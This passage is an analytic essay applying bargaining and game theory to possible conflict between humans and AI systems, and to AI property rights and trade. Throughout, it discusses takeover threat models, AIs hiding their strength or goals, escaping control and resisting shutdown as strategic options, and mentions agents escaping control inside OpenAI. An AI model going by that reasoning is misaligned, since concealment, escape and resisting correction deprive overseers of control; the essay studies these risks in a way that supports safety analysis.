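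Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between people and AI would be hard to predict. A score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over data and networks more than territory, and biological weapons might do nothing to machines. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Nobody can reliably read an AI's plans from its internal workings. AI systems also often behave unexpectedly in new surroundings, and they decide far faster than people do.

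Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, though. If both sides have no idea who would win, they can treat the chances as even and split the prize. Goldstein recognises this and adds reasons to expect the two sides to estimate their chances differently. People and machines may analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many people may also keep assuming that AI will always be obedient, in which case they would expect to win and see no reason to offer the machines anything.

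Talking may not close the gap, because each side has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, the Russians badly underrated Japan's army. Fearon points out that the Japanese couldn't have corrected them, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI could face the same problem. If it revealed a security flaw to prove that it could shut down a power grid, engineers would repair the flaw. An AI that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to pretend to be harmless, since people may attack it if they realize how strong it will become.

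*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys mathematical results that make this more precise. If both sides know the balance of power and are unsure only about each other's willingness to fight, a mediator can secure peace by proposing shares in proportion to strength. If each side knows only its own strength, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. Strong opponents will fight unless they get more than weak ones. But weak opponents will then pretend to be strong, unless claiming a large share carries some risk of war.

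These results support Goldstein's proposal to measure AI capabilities better, but accurate information can also make people more willing to fight. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Better tests might show people that they have little to fear from an AI system, or that this is their last chance to stop it.

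### When power is shifting

In a *commitment problem*, a deal would benefit both sides, but one cannot trust the other to keep it. A *power shift*, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict, can create this problem even when both sides know exactly how strong each one is. The side that is gaining strength will be able to demand better terms later, whatever it promised while it was weak.

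Goldstein explains this with two rounds of bargaining. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each round, war destroys a fifth of it, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what remains in both rounds. People would beat the AI with probability 0.9 in the first round, but only 0.1 in the second.

If people attack now, they can expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, and the AI can expect 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them in the first round is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves people at most 0.28. People can therefore rely on at most 1.28 from peace, which is less than 1.44, so they attack.

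The war is a waste, because there are deals both sides would prefer. If the AI took a quarter of the prize in each round, people would end up with 1.5 and the AI with 0.5, which is more than either expects from fighting. But once the AI is strong, it can get 0.72 in the second round, and nothing holds it to a promise to take only 0.25. Fearon stresses that the weakening side in this situation attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

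If people's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, the AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from war in the second round, so it can credibly leave people with 0.76. Peace is then worth up to 1.76 to them, and they have no reason to attack. With these numbers, they have a reason to attack only if their chance of winning would fall below 0.3.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. The table extends the example to more rounds under the same assumptions. The best credible peace gives the AI just enough that it never does better by starting a war.

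| People's chance of winning, round by round | Value to people of attacking now | Value of the best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.28 | People attack |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 1.44 | 1.76 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.60 | 2.12 | People attack |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.60 | 3.80 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5.04 | 4.76 | People attack |

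In both five-round cases, people would almost certainly lose a war by the end. If their strength falls suddenly, the AI is dominant for four of the five rounds and can demand a total of 2.88. If it falls gradually, the AI's threat of war is never worth more than 1.2, and people can enjoy most of the prize while they are still strong. Goldstein notes that a slow transition also gives the weakening side time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach a deal with its rival.

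But in the last row, adding two more rounds of AI dominance at the end brings back the reason to attack, though the decline is just as gradual. People who recommend a slow transition seldom mention this limit. A slow transition makes peace easier only if it is slow compared with how far ahead people care about. In Powell's version, the rounds go on forever, the sides are patient and power shifts once. The weakening side attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. When war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), a fall of more than 0.25 is enough. When war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough, because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

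Goldstein expects the shift to be large and perhaps sudden because AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may increasingly improve themselves. But none of these trends measures the chance of winning a war. If a system suddenly gets better at programming, that chance changes only as fast as the system can use its new skill to gain weapons, factories, money or control of other machines.

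The examples also leave out the main reason for building AI, that it could make the prize bigger. If, in the first example, an AI left in peace would multiply the second-round prize by g, and people would lose this growth by destroying it, then peace is worth up to 1 + 0.28g to people. This exceeds 1.44 once g is above about 1.57. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts in order to increase such gains.

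In every case in the table where war breaks out, people start it, and they win nine times out of ten. Their victory would stop or delay the transition, so a forecast of war is not necessarily a forecast that machines will take over. Goldstein adds that a rising AI may foresee the attack and strike first, but it would probably lose while it is weak. It would do better to hide its strength and wait.

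Treating humanity as a single player also makes a preventive attack on AI look more likely than it is. People who see an AI growing stronger can easily retrain it or switch it off while it still runs on their computers. If destroying it did people almost no harm, Powell's condition would favour doing so at the first sign of a lasting shift in power. But each company profits from its own systems, and each government worries that others will keep theirs, so humanity could fail to act even when acting would be in its common interest.

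### Deals that change the balance of power

Some things that people and AIs might bargain over are themselves sources of power. An AI that agrees to let people keep an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and so do people who agree to let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

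Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that makes war over such issues look less likely. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. The rising side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other side indifferent between conceding and going to war. Fighting becomes certain only when a single concession would shift the chances of winning by a large amount, at least 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the prize. People could therefore lose control without a war by granting one permission at a time, each too small to fight over.

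Machines might be better than states at making credible promises. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that AIs bargaining with each other could make commitments that humans can't, and verify them with tools that read a system's internal workings. If people could use such tools too, they might have reason to believe an AI's promise to take only a quarter of the prize. But they would have to trust the tools' readings of a system that may understand the tools better than they do, and be sure that the system couldn't change itself afterwards.

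### Fear of attack, and limits on a war

War can also start because striking first is an advantage. Suppose attacking raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. Powell shows that no peaceful division holds once 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. For two equal sides and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, this happens when attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to above 0.625. A surprise attack on computer networks might well give an attacker that large an advantage. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace is one stable outcome if the AI's incentive to fight is weak enough, but that incentive grows stronger the more the AI expects people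 to shut it down.

A few dangerous AI systems could be enough to ruin trust in all of them. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which nearly everyone prefers peace, but a small number of players will attack whatever happens, and nobody can tell who they are. Fear of these aggressors leads the peaceful players with the least to lose to attack too. That gives players with slightly more to lose a reason to attack, and so on. If striking first helps enough and nobody knows much about what others would lose by fighting, war becomes certain even when real aggressors are extremely rare. People who can't distinguish a misaligned AI from a harmless one might be in this position.

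Goldstein's third cause of war concerns how violent a war becomes once it has begun. Each side can fight a total war, trying to disable the other completely, or a limited one. He models this choice as a *stag hunt*, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each is safer not cooperating if it doubts that the other will. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the AI's.

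| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| People fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If people think the AI will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q to them, and total war is worth 0.1(1 − q) + 0.3q. With these payoffs, restraint is better only if q is above 0.5, so each side has to think the other is more likely than not to hold back.

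Human enemies have often managed this with the help of *focal points*, lines so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. The economist Thomas Schelling's examples include a coastline and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they protect both sides in the same way. An army may spare the enemy's cities to keep its own safe. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect in return, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests creating symmetry deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the city were attacked.

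This is the weakest of his three arguments for expecting a war, though it does give good reason to think a war would be terrible. Fearon thinks two parties should easily solve a stag hunt by communicating. Powell says such games explain war poorly unless something also explains why the players end up at the outcome that is worse for both. If both sides expect any war to become total, they also expect it to destroy more, which raises d, widens the bargaining range and gives them a stronger reason to settle. Nuclear weapons have had a similar effect on the states that own them.

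### When one side can win at almost no cost

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and he thinks bargaining models don't apply to much stronger ones, just as they don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills." In the formula, the weaker side's best possible deal shrinks towards nothing as p approaches 1 and d approaches 0. A bargaining range still exists in theory, but the stronger side has hardly any reason to look for a deal within it.

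Powell describes another cause of war, in which a state attacks because guarding against its rival indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. A superintelligence that left people free might have to keep guarding against their building a competitor. If this used more resources than a war would destroy, peace would no longer leave a surplus to share. The AI could still restrict people without killing them, but that would be forcible disempowerment rather than a settlement.

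Barnett argues for optimism on the grounds that war usually leaves both sides worse off than compromise. That claim can't by itself show that people would be safe beside the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It applies best to an earlier period, when AI systems are strong enough to bargain but not strong enough to win without heavy losses. People also have the most reason to attack during that period, because power is shifting. If the period is short, both sides will know that any deal they make is unlikely to last.

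### States that fear losing the race

Wars over AI could also break out between groups of people, even if no machine has goals of its own. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first may expect to be at that rival's mercy afterwards. It might gladly settle for a share of the benefits if the rival could guarantee one, but no alliance or court could make a country with such an advantage keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem from the side of the United States. Other countries may doubt an American promise because breaking it would bring such large gains. Even if they believe that American leaders mean well now, they may expect those leaders to change once overwhelming power is within reach.

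*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the reason to race for superintelligence also gives rivals a reason to attack. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and governments know it, each will see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. The paper treats the race as another problem of trust, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will.

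It is less clear whether governments would go as far as war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But it also suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. That protection would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

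The destruction a nuclear war would cause is a stronger reason for restraint. In Powell's model, if fighting would destroy more than half of what the states are competing for, no shift in power makes it worthwhile. Sabotage destroys much less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance, through anything from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. It compares this threat with nuclear deterrence and says the leading AI powers are already in this position. The bargaining model fits the prediction of sabotage, but only while each side expects the other not to escalate, and a missile strike on a data centre would make that expectation hard to sustain.

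Fearon himself doubts that AI will upset the nuclear balance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even very capable AI won't let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop every missile. Nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, the power shift between nuclear states will be much smaller than supporters of a race assume. His argument is more convincing for the first human-level systems than for a superintelligence that has had years to invent and build. In the same collection, Karl Mueller objects that leaders who believe a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack even if they are mistaken.

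The collection also complicates the case for a slow transition. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's AI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes everyone cut corners on safety. In the bargaining model, slowing down makes a power shift easier to accept but gives the two sides longer to misjudge each other. A slowdown would reduce the risk of war most reliably if each side could also see what the other was building. That is harder for AI than for missiles, because satellite photos of a data centre don't show what is running inside it.

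### De Garis's forecast of a war over building the machines

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, made the most confident forecast of a war between people over AI. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than us. One side, the Cosmists, would want to build them and would see doing so almost as a religious duty. The other side, the Terrans, would fear that the machines might exterminate humanity, and would kill the Cosmists to prevent that. He expected the war late in this century, and he extrapolated from the rising death tolls of major wars since the early nineteenth century to conclude that it would kill billions.

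The logic of preventive war gives this forecast some support. Terrans who believed that artilects would be unbeatable would have to act before anyone built them, and each advance would make waiting more dangerous. Promises from the Cosmists wouldn't help, since the Terrans would expect nobody to be able to control the machines afterwards. Pride or ideology can also remove any middle ground, as Baliga and Sjöström note, and there might be very little of it between people who think they are saving humanity and people who think they are creating gods.

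But governments could compromise between building the machines and not building them. They could delay the machines, cap their abilities, restrict them to certain uses or allow only a few closely inspected projects. Fearon thinks most issues that look indivisible can be divided in ways like these or traded against something else. Enforcing a compromise is harder than finding one. A cap on AI abilities prevents the power shift that would drive the Terrans to attack only if they can check that the Cosmists are keeping to it.

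De Garis also has to explain how a disagreement about superintelligence would become a war. Supporters and opponents live in the same countries, work in the same companies and vote in the same elections. Opponents who win power can pass a law and have the police enforce it. A world war would need whole states to line up on each side, but states have other interests, and a government that opposed superintelligence might still build it if it thought its enemies were about to. De Garis assumed that the two camps would harden over decades, but if superintelligence arrives within a few years, the decision may be made before most people have joined a side.

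De Garis's estimate of the deaths is even weaker. He extrapolates from a handful of great wars, so the trend depends heavily on which war he starts with, and it hasn't continued since 1945 because the most powerful states have avoided fighting each other directly. The war he describes could happen, and the bargaining model explains why each side might think it had to fight. But to be confident that it will happen, he would need to show that no inspection scheme, ban or bargain will work, and that the two camps will command armies before the question is settled, and he assumes most of this instead.

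## Trade, property and law as reasons to expect peace

Matthew Barnett expects compromise to hold even between people and machines that share none of their goals, whereas de Garis thought people would go to war over the machines because no compromise could hold. Barnett (2024) points out in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* that an AI might do what a person wants because it has the same values, or because it gets something in return. In his example, someone hires an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The AI does the job well without having been given human values, because it wants wages to spend on paperclips.

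Barnett argues that such an AI would usually do better by earning money lawfully than by trying to take over the world. A takeover attempt could fail, and the AI could lose everything. Each ally it recruited would also make it more likely that somebody discovered the plan. An exceptionally able AI could earn very high wages instead. People, who own nearly all the capital at the start, could live off it and public benefits, much as retired people do now.

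The strength of this argument depends on how much an AI could get lawfully. If an AI values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, as the paperclip maker would, a takeover is the better gamble when p(1 − d) is more than s, where p is the probability that the takeover succeeds, d is the fraction of the world's resources it would destroy, and s is the share the AI could get lawfully. An AI that could expect half the world's resources would need better than even odds. But one of a million equally successful AIs could expect only a millionth, so a two-in-a-million chance of taking everything would be the better gamble even if the attempt destroyed a third of the resources. Good wages won't keep such an AI peaceful unless its rivals make success almost impossible. An AI that values extra resources much less once it has plenty is easier to satisfy.

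In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett applies the argument to the first misaligned agents, which he expects to be too weak to take over. He argues that these agents have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape if people own them and can switch them off at will. Most of them could pursue their goals openly if they could own property and make contracts. He would also keep some controls, and he accepts that no contract will satisfy an AI that wants to steal for its own sake, though he thinks such goals are rare.

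Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. An AI that may own property could still gain by secretly releasing a virus that killed its human business partners. If the crime would double its wealth when undetected and lose it everything when caught, a 40% chance of being caught wouldn't deter it, because its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it already has. Byrnes thinks human law works partly because almost everyone wants to fit in, and he doesn't expect machines to share that wish. Barnett answered that social scientists trace most war and crime to incentives and failed coordination, which laws can change. That's a fair reply about most crimes, but some crimes could kill billions of people, and the police would have to prevent every one of those.

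Barnett estimates about a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction, assuming that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. He also thinks it "highly likely" that people will at some point trade with AIs that don't share their exact values. Neither estimate gives the probability of peace. A takeover that killed a tenth of humanity wouldn't count towards the 5%, and people could trade with AIs for decades before the AIs attacked them.

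### Why AIs might protect human property

Barnett also argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property even after people have become defenceless. Better models will make today's AIs obsolete, so each AI might one day need the protection it had denied to people. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) develops this idea more fully, using Alaska as an example. Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't take Alaskans' property partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would collapse. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and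 wrecked an economy that war had already damaged.

This argument can hold even if AIs neither like people nor need anything from them, as long as seizing people's property would destroy more wealth than people own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share, they own everything, but mistrust and lost investment then destroy a fraction q of it. They end up with 1 − q instead of 1 − h, so they gain only if q is less than h. Seizure therefore becomes less worthwhile as people's share shrinks. If people owned half of all wealth, AIs would gain by seizing it even if that destroyed a fifth of the total, but if people owned 1%, a loss of 2% would be enough to deter them.

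But q depends on whether AIs see the seizure as a threat to themselves. If Congress could seize Alaskans' property, Texans would worry about their own, because Alaskans are citizens like them. The line between people and machines is much more obvious than the line between Alaskans and Texans, and a legal system can exclude a whole class of people without frightening those it protects. Before the American Civil War, the law denied enslaved people any property, while slaveholders traded land and cotton with confidence in their own titles.

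Assadi recognises this danger. He lists three rules that could replace the present one: property only for AIs, property only for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or property only for a single superintelligence. He argues against the first on the grounds that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to wars of extermination, and that coalitions mixing people and AIs are at least as likely. He adds that denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, because slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. He also thinks paying AIs wages would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, since only a well-aligned AI would choose to repay the cost of its training.

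Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to act as a single group. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs couldn't make their promises fully credible by sharing their code. If several AIs jointly built another AI to enforce a treaty, one of them might hide a back door in it. Assadi also observes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't rob him. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller, and people may have no such protector once AIs hold most of the power.

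A single superintelligence would have no other AIs to reassure. Assadi thinks one could emerge if AI software improved itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips, and gives that a 5–10% chance. METR's later report, from November 2026, on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic makes his estimate look low. But research that speeds up while companies keep adding chips may not speed up enough to sustain an explosion on a fixed number of them. Even if an explosion happened, several companies could end up with comparable systems.

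### How contracts could change the game

Assadi's argument is about AIs that already have rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review, examines which rights would bring peace. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company would rather have an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so a misaligned AI can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it, and the police to support the owner. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting adds no deterrent, because it already expects to lose everything.

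They model this as a game. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the payoff to people, and the second is the payoff to the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
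| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the AI faces the same incentive, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. This makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the crucial assumption is that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth more than mutual peace. If such an attack were so destructive that the attacker got only 2900, neither side would gain by breaking a peace. Salib and Goldstein grant that other games are plausible and choose this one because it is the hardest to escape.

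Giving AIs a legal right not to be harmed could produce peace, but a fragile one. Suppose the law stops people from deleting an AI or changing its goals, but lets them make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI gets 1500 and people get 3500. The AI prefers this to fighting, which would bring it 1000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3000. To satisfy both sides, there must therefore be more than 4000 to divide. Here there is 5000, which is also the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent. If that figure were 3999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides. People would also put themselves at risk if they stopped exploiting the AI, because it could then gain 5000 by attacking them.

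The right isn't very credible either. Whatever it gives the AI, it takes from people, so the AI will suspect that they mean to abolish it later. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack early, as in any power shift.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Without courts, each party to a sale does best by taking the goods or the money and giving nothing in return. A court can make the cheat pay damages. In their example, each party then gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the deal and 2 if either breaks it. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the loser would have no court left to turn to. But a court can enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to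 sue prevents people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

Contracts divide one large gamble into many small exchanges that benefit both sides. An attack gains the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. Each exchange gains each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of this calculation and say that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges required. That's true only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, all of them together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI could discount the future by at most about 20% a year. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. The discount has to include the risk that trade might end for any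 reason, such as a change in the law or a newer model taking the AI's customers.

The model also fixes the reward for attacking at 5000, even though trade makes both sides richer. If each side instead saved its earnings and a successful attacker took them all, the reward would rise by 3 with every exchange. If δ is 0.9999, all future trade is worth 30,000, and a successful surprise attack would be worth more than that after about 8,300 exchanges. Peace would last longer if the gains from trade grew along with the wealth that an attacker could take.

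Even when trade is worth more than 5000, each side has to trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If all future trade is worth T, a side should expect to do better by trading only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is above 1000/(T − 4000). That threshold is about 99.9% when T is 5001, 50% when T is 6000, and about 4% when T is 30,000. This supports Salib and Goldstein's advice to grant AIs rights early, before they are dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals that people mean to cooperate.

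Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that commerce changes how rivals behave. But in both cases the groups had similar abilities, and neither could have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own.

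Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which might escape human control but would risk a great deal in a war. They think people can control weaker systems without granting them rights, and give the example of GPT-4, which its makers could switch off instantly. If the first candidates for rights are strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, they write, "We are dead either way." The agents that escaped control inside OpenAI in July 2026 suggest that moderately powerful AIs may not be far off.

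Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become unbeatable by letting it buy computing power, weapons or influence. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, make them record how they use their computers, and deny them rights to privacy and to copy themselves freely. They argue that rights would at worst postpone a war that would otherwise come at once. But delay favours the side that is gaining strength, so if the limits on self-improvement fail, granting rights could make things worse.

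### What people would have to sell

The gains in this model continue only while people have something that AIs want to buy. A person has a *comparative advantage* over an AI in a product if they give up less of other goods to make it, even if they are worse at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or write 100 reports, and a person can make 1 chip or write 10 reports. The AI gives up one chip for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. At a price of half a chip per report, a person who spends the hour writing earns 5 chips instead of making 1. The AI pays 5 chips for the 10 reports instead of giving up 10 chips to write them itself, so it saves 5 chips for each hour the person works.

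Now suppose the person's land and electricity would let the AI make 20 extra chips an hour. If the AI seizes them, it gains those 20 chips but loses the 5 it was saving through trade, a net gain of 15. Comparative advantage implies that both sides do better by trading than by working separately, but not that the AI does better by trading than by stealing. The AI could offer to rent the land, but it would have to pay, and the person might have nowhere left to grow food. Unless something else restrains the AI, peace depends on whether it would lose more by attacking than it would gain from 15 extra chips an hour for as long as it held the land.

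The table shows what happens as the AI improves, assuming that the land and electricity always give the AI an extra fifth of an hour of its own work, and that the AI pays half of what it would cost to write the reports itself.

| What the AI can produce in an hour | Chips saved per human hour through trade | Chips gained per hour through seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips or 100 reports | 5 | 20 |
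| 1,000 chips or 1,000 reports | 5 | 200 |
| 1,000 chips or 100 reports | 50 | 200 |
| 100 chips or 1,000 reports | 0 | 20 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that the better an AI becomes at what it values most, the more it gains by leaving other work to people. This holds when the AI improves only at making chips, but then trade and seizing the land both become worth ten times as much. If the AI improves equally at both tasks, the gains from trade stay the same while the land becomes more valuable. If it improves only at writing reports, it gives up a tenth of a chip for each report, just as the person does, so no rate of exchange benefits both.

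The original AI would never pay more than 10 chips for an hour of human writing. If AIs bid up the price of land and energy until an hour's food and shelter cost 11 chips, people couldn't live on their wages, even though they would still have a comparative advantage. People with property or public benefits could survive, but they would then be relying on the law rather than the value of their work.

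Salib and Goldstein recognise a related limit. An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time as a busy lawyer does. If it runs short of specialised chips, which people don't need to live, it might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in energy or vaccine designs. If it runs short of energy, feeding workers would use up what it lacks, and it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that a powerful AI would solve that problem by building fusion reactors. That might happen, but making more chips also takes land and energy, so an AI that was first short of chips could soon want more of both.

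### Sunlight, horses and land

Yudkowsky argues against relying on trade in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence likewise won't leave Earth its sunlight unless it cares about something on Earth.

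Offering to pay for the sunlight would help only if people could produce more with it, by the superintelligence's own standards, than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. It also didn't ensure that Europeans would leave Native Americans their land, because the land could be worth more to the newcomers than trade with its owners. In the chip example, likewise, the land is worth 20 chips and the labour 5.

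The horse comparison leaves out property rights and voluntary trade, which Barnett and Assadi rely on most. Horses never owned their pastures and couldn't refuse a bad offer, so nobody was trading with them. A retired person may produce nothing anyone wants to buy and still live comfortably, because courts protect their savings. However, Native Americans' treaties didn't protect them when the stronger side had more to gain by breaking the agreements.

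Yudkowsky's essay makes a narrower case than its title suggests. He says he is refuting one bad argument, that a superintelligence would be safe even if it cared nothing for people, because the solar system is so large. He succeeds, and he also shows that comparative advantage can't guarantee human survival. But his example starts with a superintelligence that can enclose the Sun and take Earth's light without loss to itself. The example doesn't show what AIs would do while people could still inflict serious losses in a war, or while other AIs had an interest in upholding the law.

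### How much an AI would have to care

Paul Christiano offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on trade. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence might still care slightly about the creatures that already exist, as people often do, and that even very slight concern could be enough because sparing humanity would take so few of its resources. This fits the later history of horses in the United States, whose number fell from around 20 million early in the twentieth century to a few million by about 1960, then partly recovered because people enjoyed riding them.

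Yudkowsky's figures help to show how little an AI could care about human survival and still keep people alive. If human survival makes up a fraction v of everything an AI values, the AI will keep humans alive as long as doing so takes a smaller fraction than v of its resources. Leaving Earth all its sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI with v equal to one in a trillion wouldn't do it. But Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The same AI would give up nearly 500 times that much. It might move people into artificial habitats and use the Earth for something else, which would keep them alive but give them no say in what happened to them.

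Keeping people alive would take a much larger share of the AI's resources at the start, when it had only Earth's. People use about a third of the planet's land for farming, and it would take many years to feed everyone from much less. If the AI compared this with what it owned at the time, it would have to care about people far more than one part in a trillion to keep them alive. But it would lose relatively little by waiting if it counted everything it might own over the next billion years.

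Critics of the Arnault comparison suggest a different one, in which he has taken over a small company that paid its founder $77 a year, and the founder asks for a pension of the same amount. Most people would expect Arnault to agree, because the founder wants to keep something they already had. But nobody knows whether training would give an AI that kind of sympathy, and other slight preferences, such as a taste for power over others, are just as conceivable. Christiano's argument makes extinction look less certain, but it gives much weaker reason to expect that people would be free, or even that there would be no violence. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a takeover that spared people would still disempower them and probably make the future much worse.

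### Which conditions would last

As AI improved, the conditions for peace would weaken at different times. Human labour would probably lose its value to AIs first, except in jobs where AIs improved slowly or preferred to deal with people. An AI would also have less to lose by fighting as its weapons improved and its factories needed fewer human workers. To keep an AI's potential losses from war high, Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch, even an unreliable one, or a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency. Either would only have to make attacking people worse for the AI than peace, not guarantee a human victory. But an AI that expected to build its own chip factories out of people's reach would have a reason to delay an attack until it had them.

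Assadi's legal argument depends more on how far the strongest AI is ahead of its rivals than on how far AIs are ahead of people. If thousands of AIs of similar strength depended on the same courts and contracts, each could have a reason to uphold the law, even if each were a million times more capable than any person. But if one AI pulled far ahead, or if the leading AIs learned to trust one another completely, those AIs could take human property without endangering their own. A single dominant AI could still spare people out of slight concern for them, and doing so would take a smaller share of its wealth as it grew richer.

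A forecast of peace is easiest to defend for a period in which many AIs of similar ability need human labour, obey shared laws and would lose heavily in a war. A longer forecast requires evidence that AIs will remain rivals that depend on the same legal system as people, or that their training will leave them with some concern for humans. Barnett and Assadi give reasons why this could happen, but neither shows that it must.

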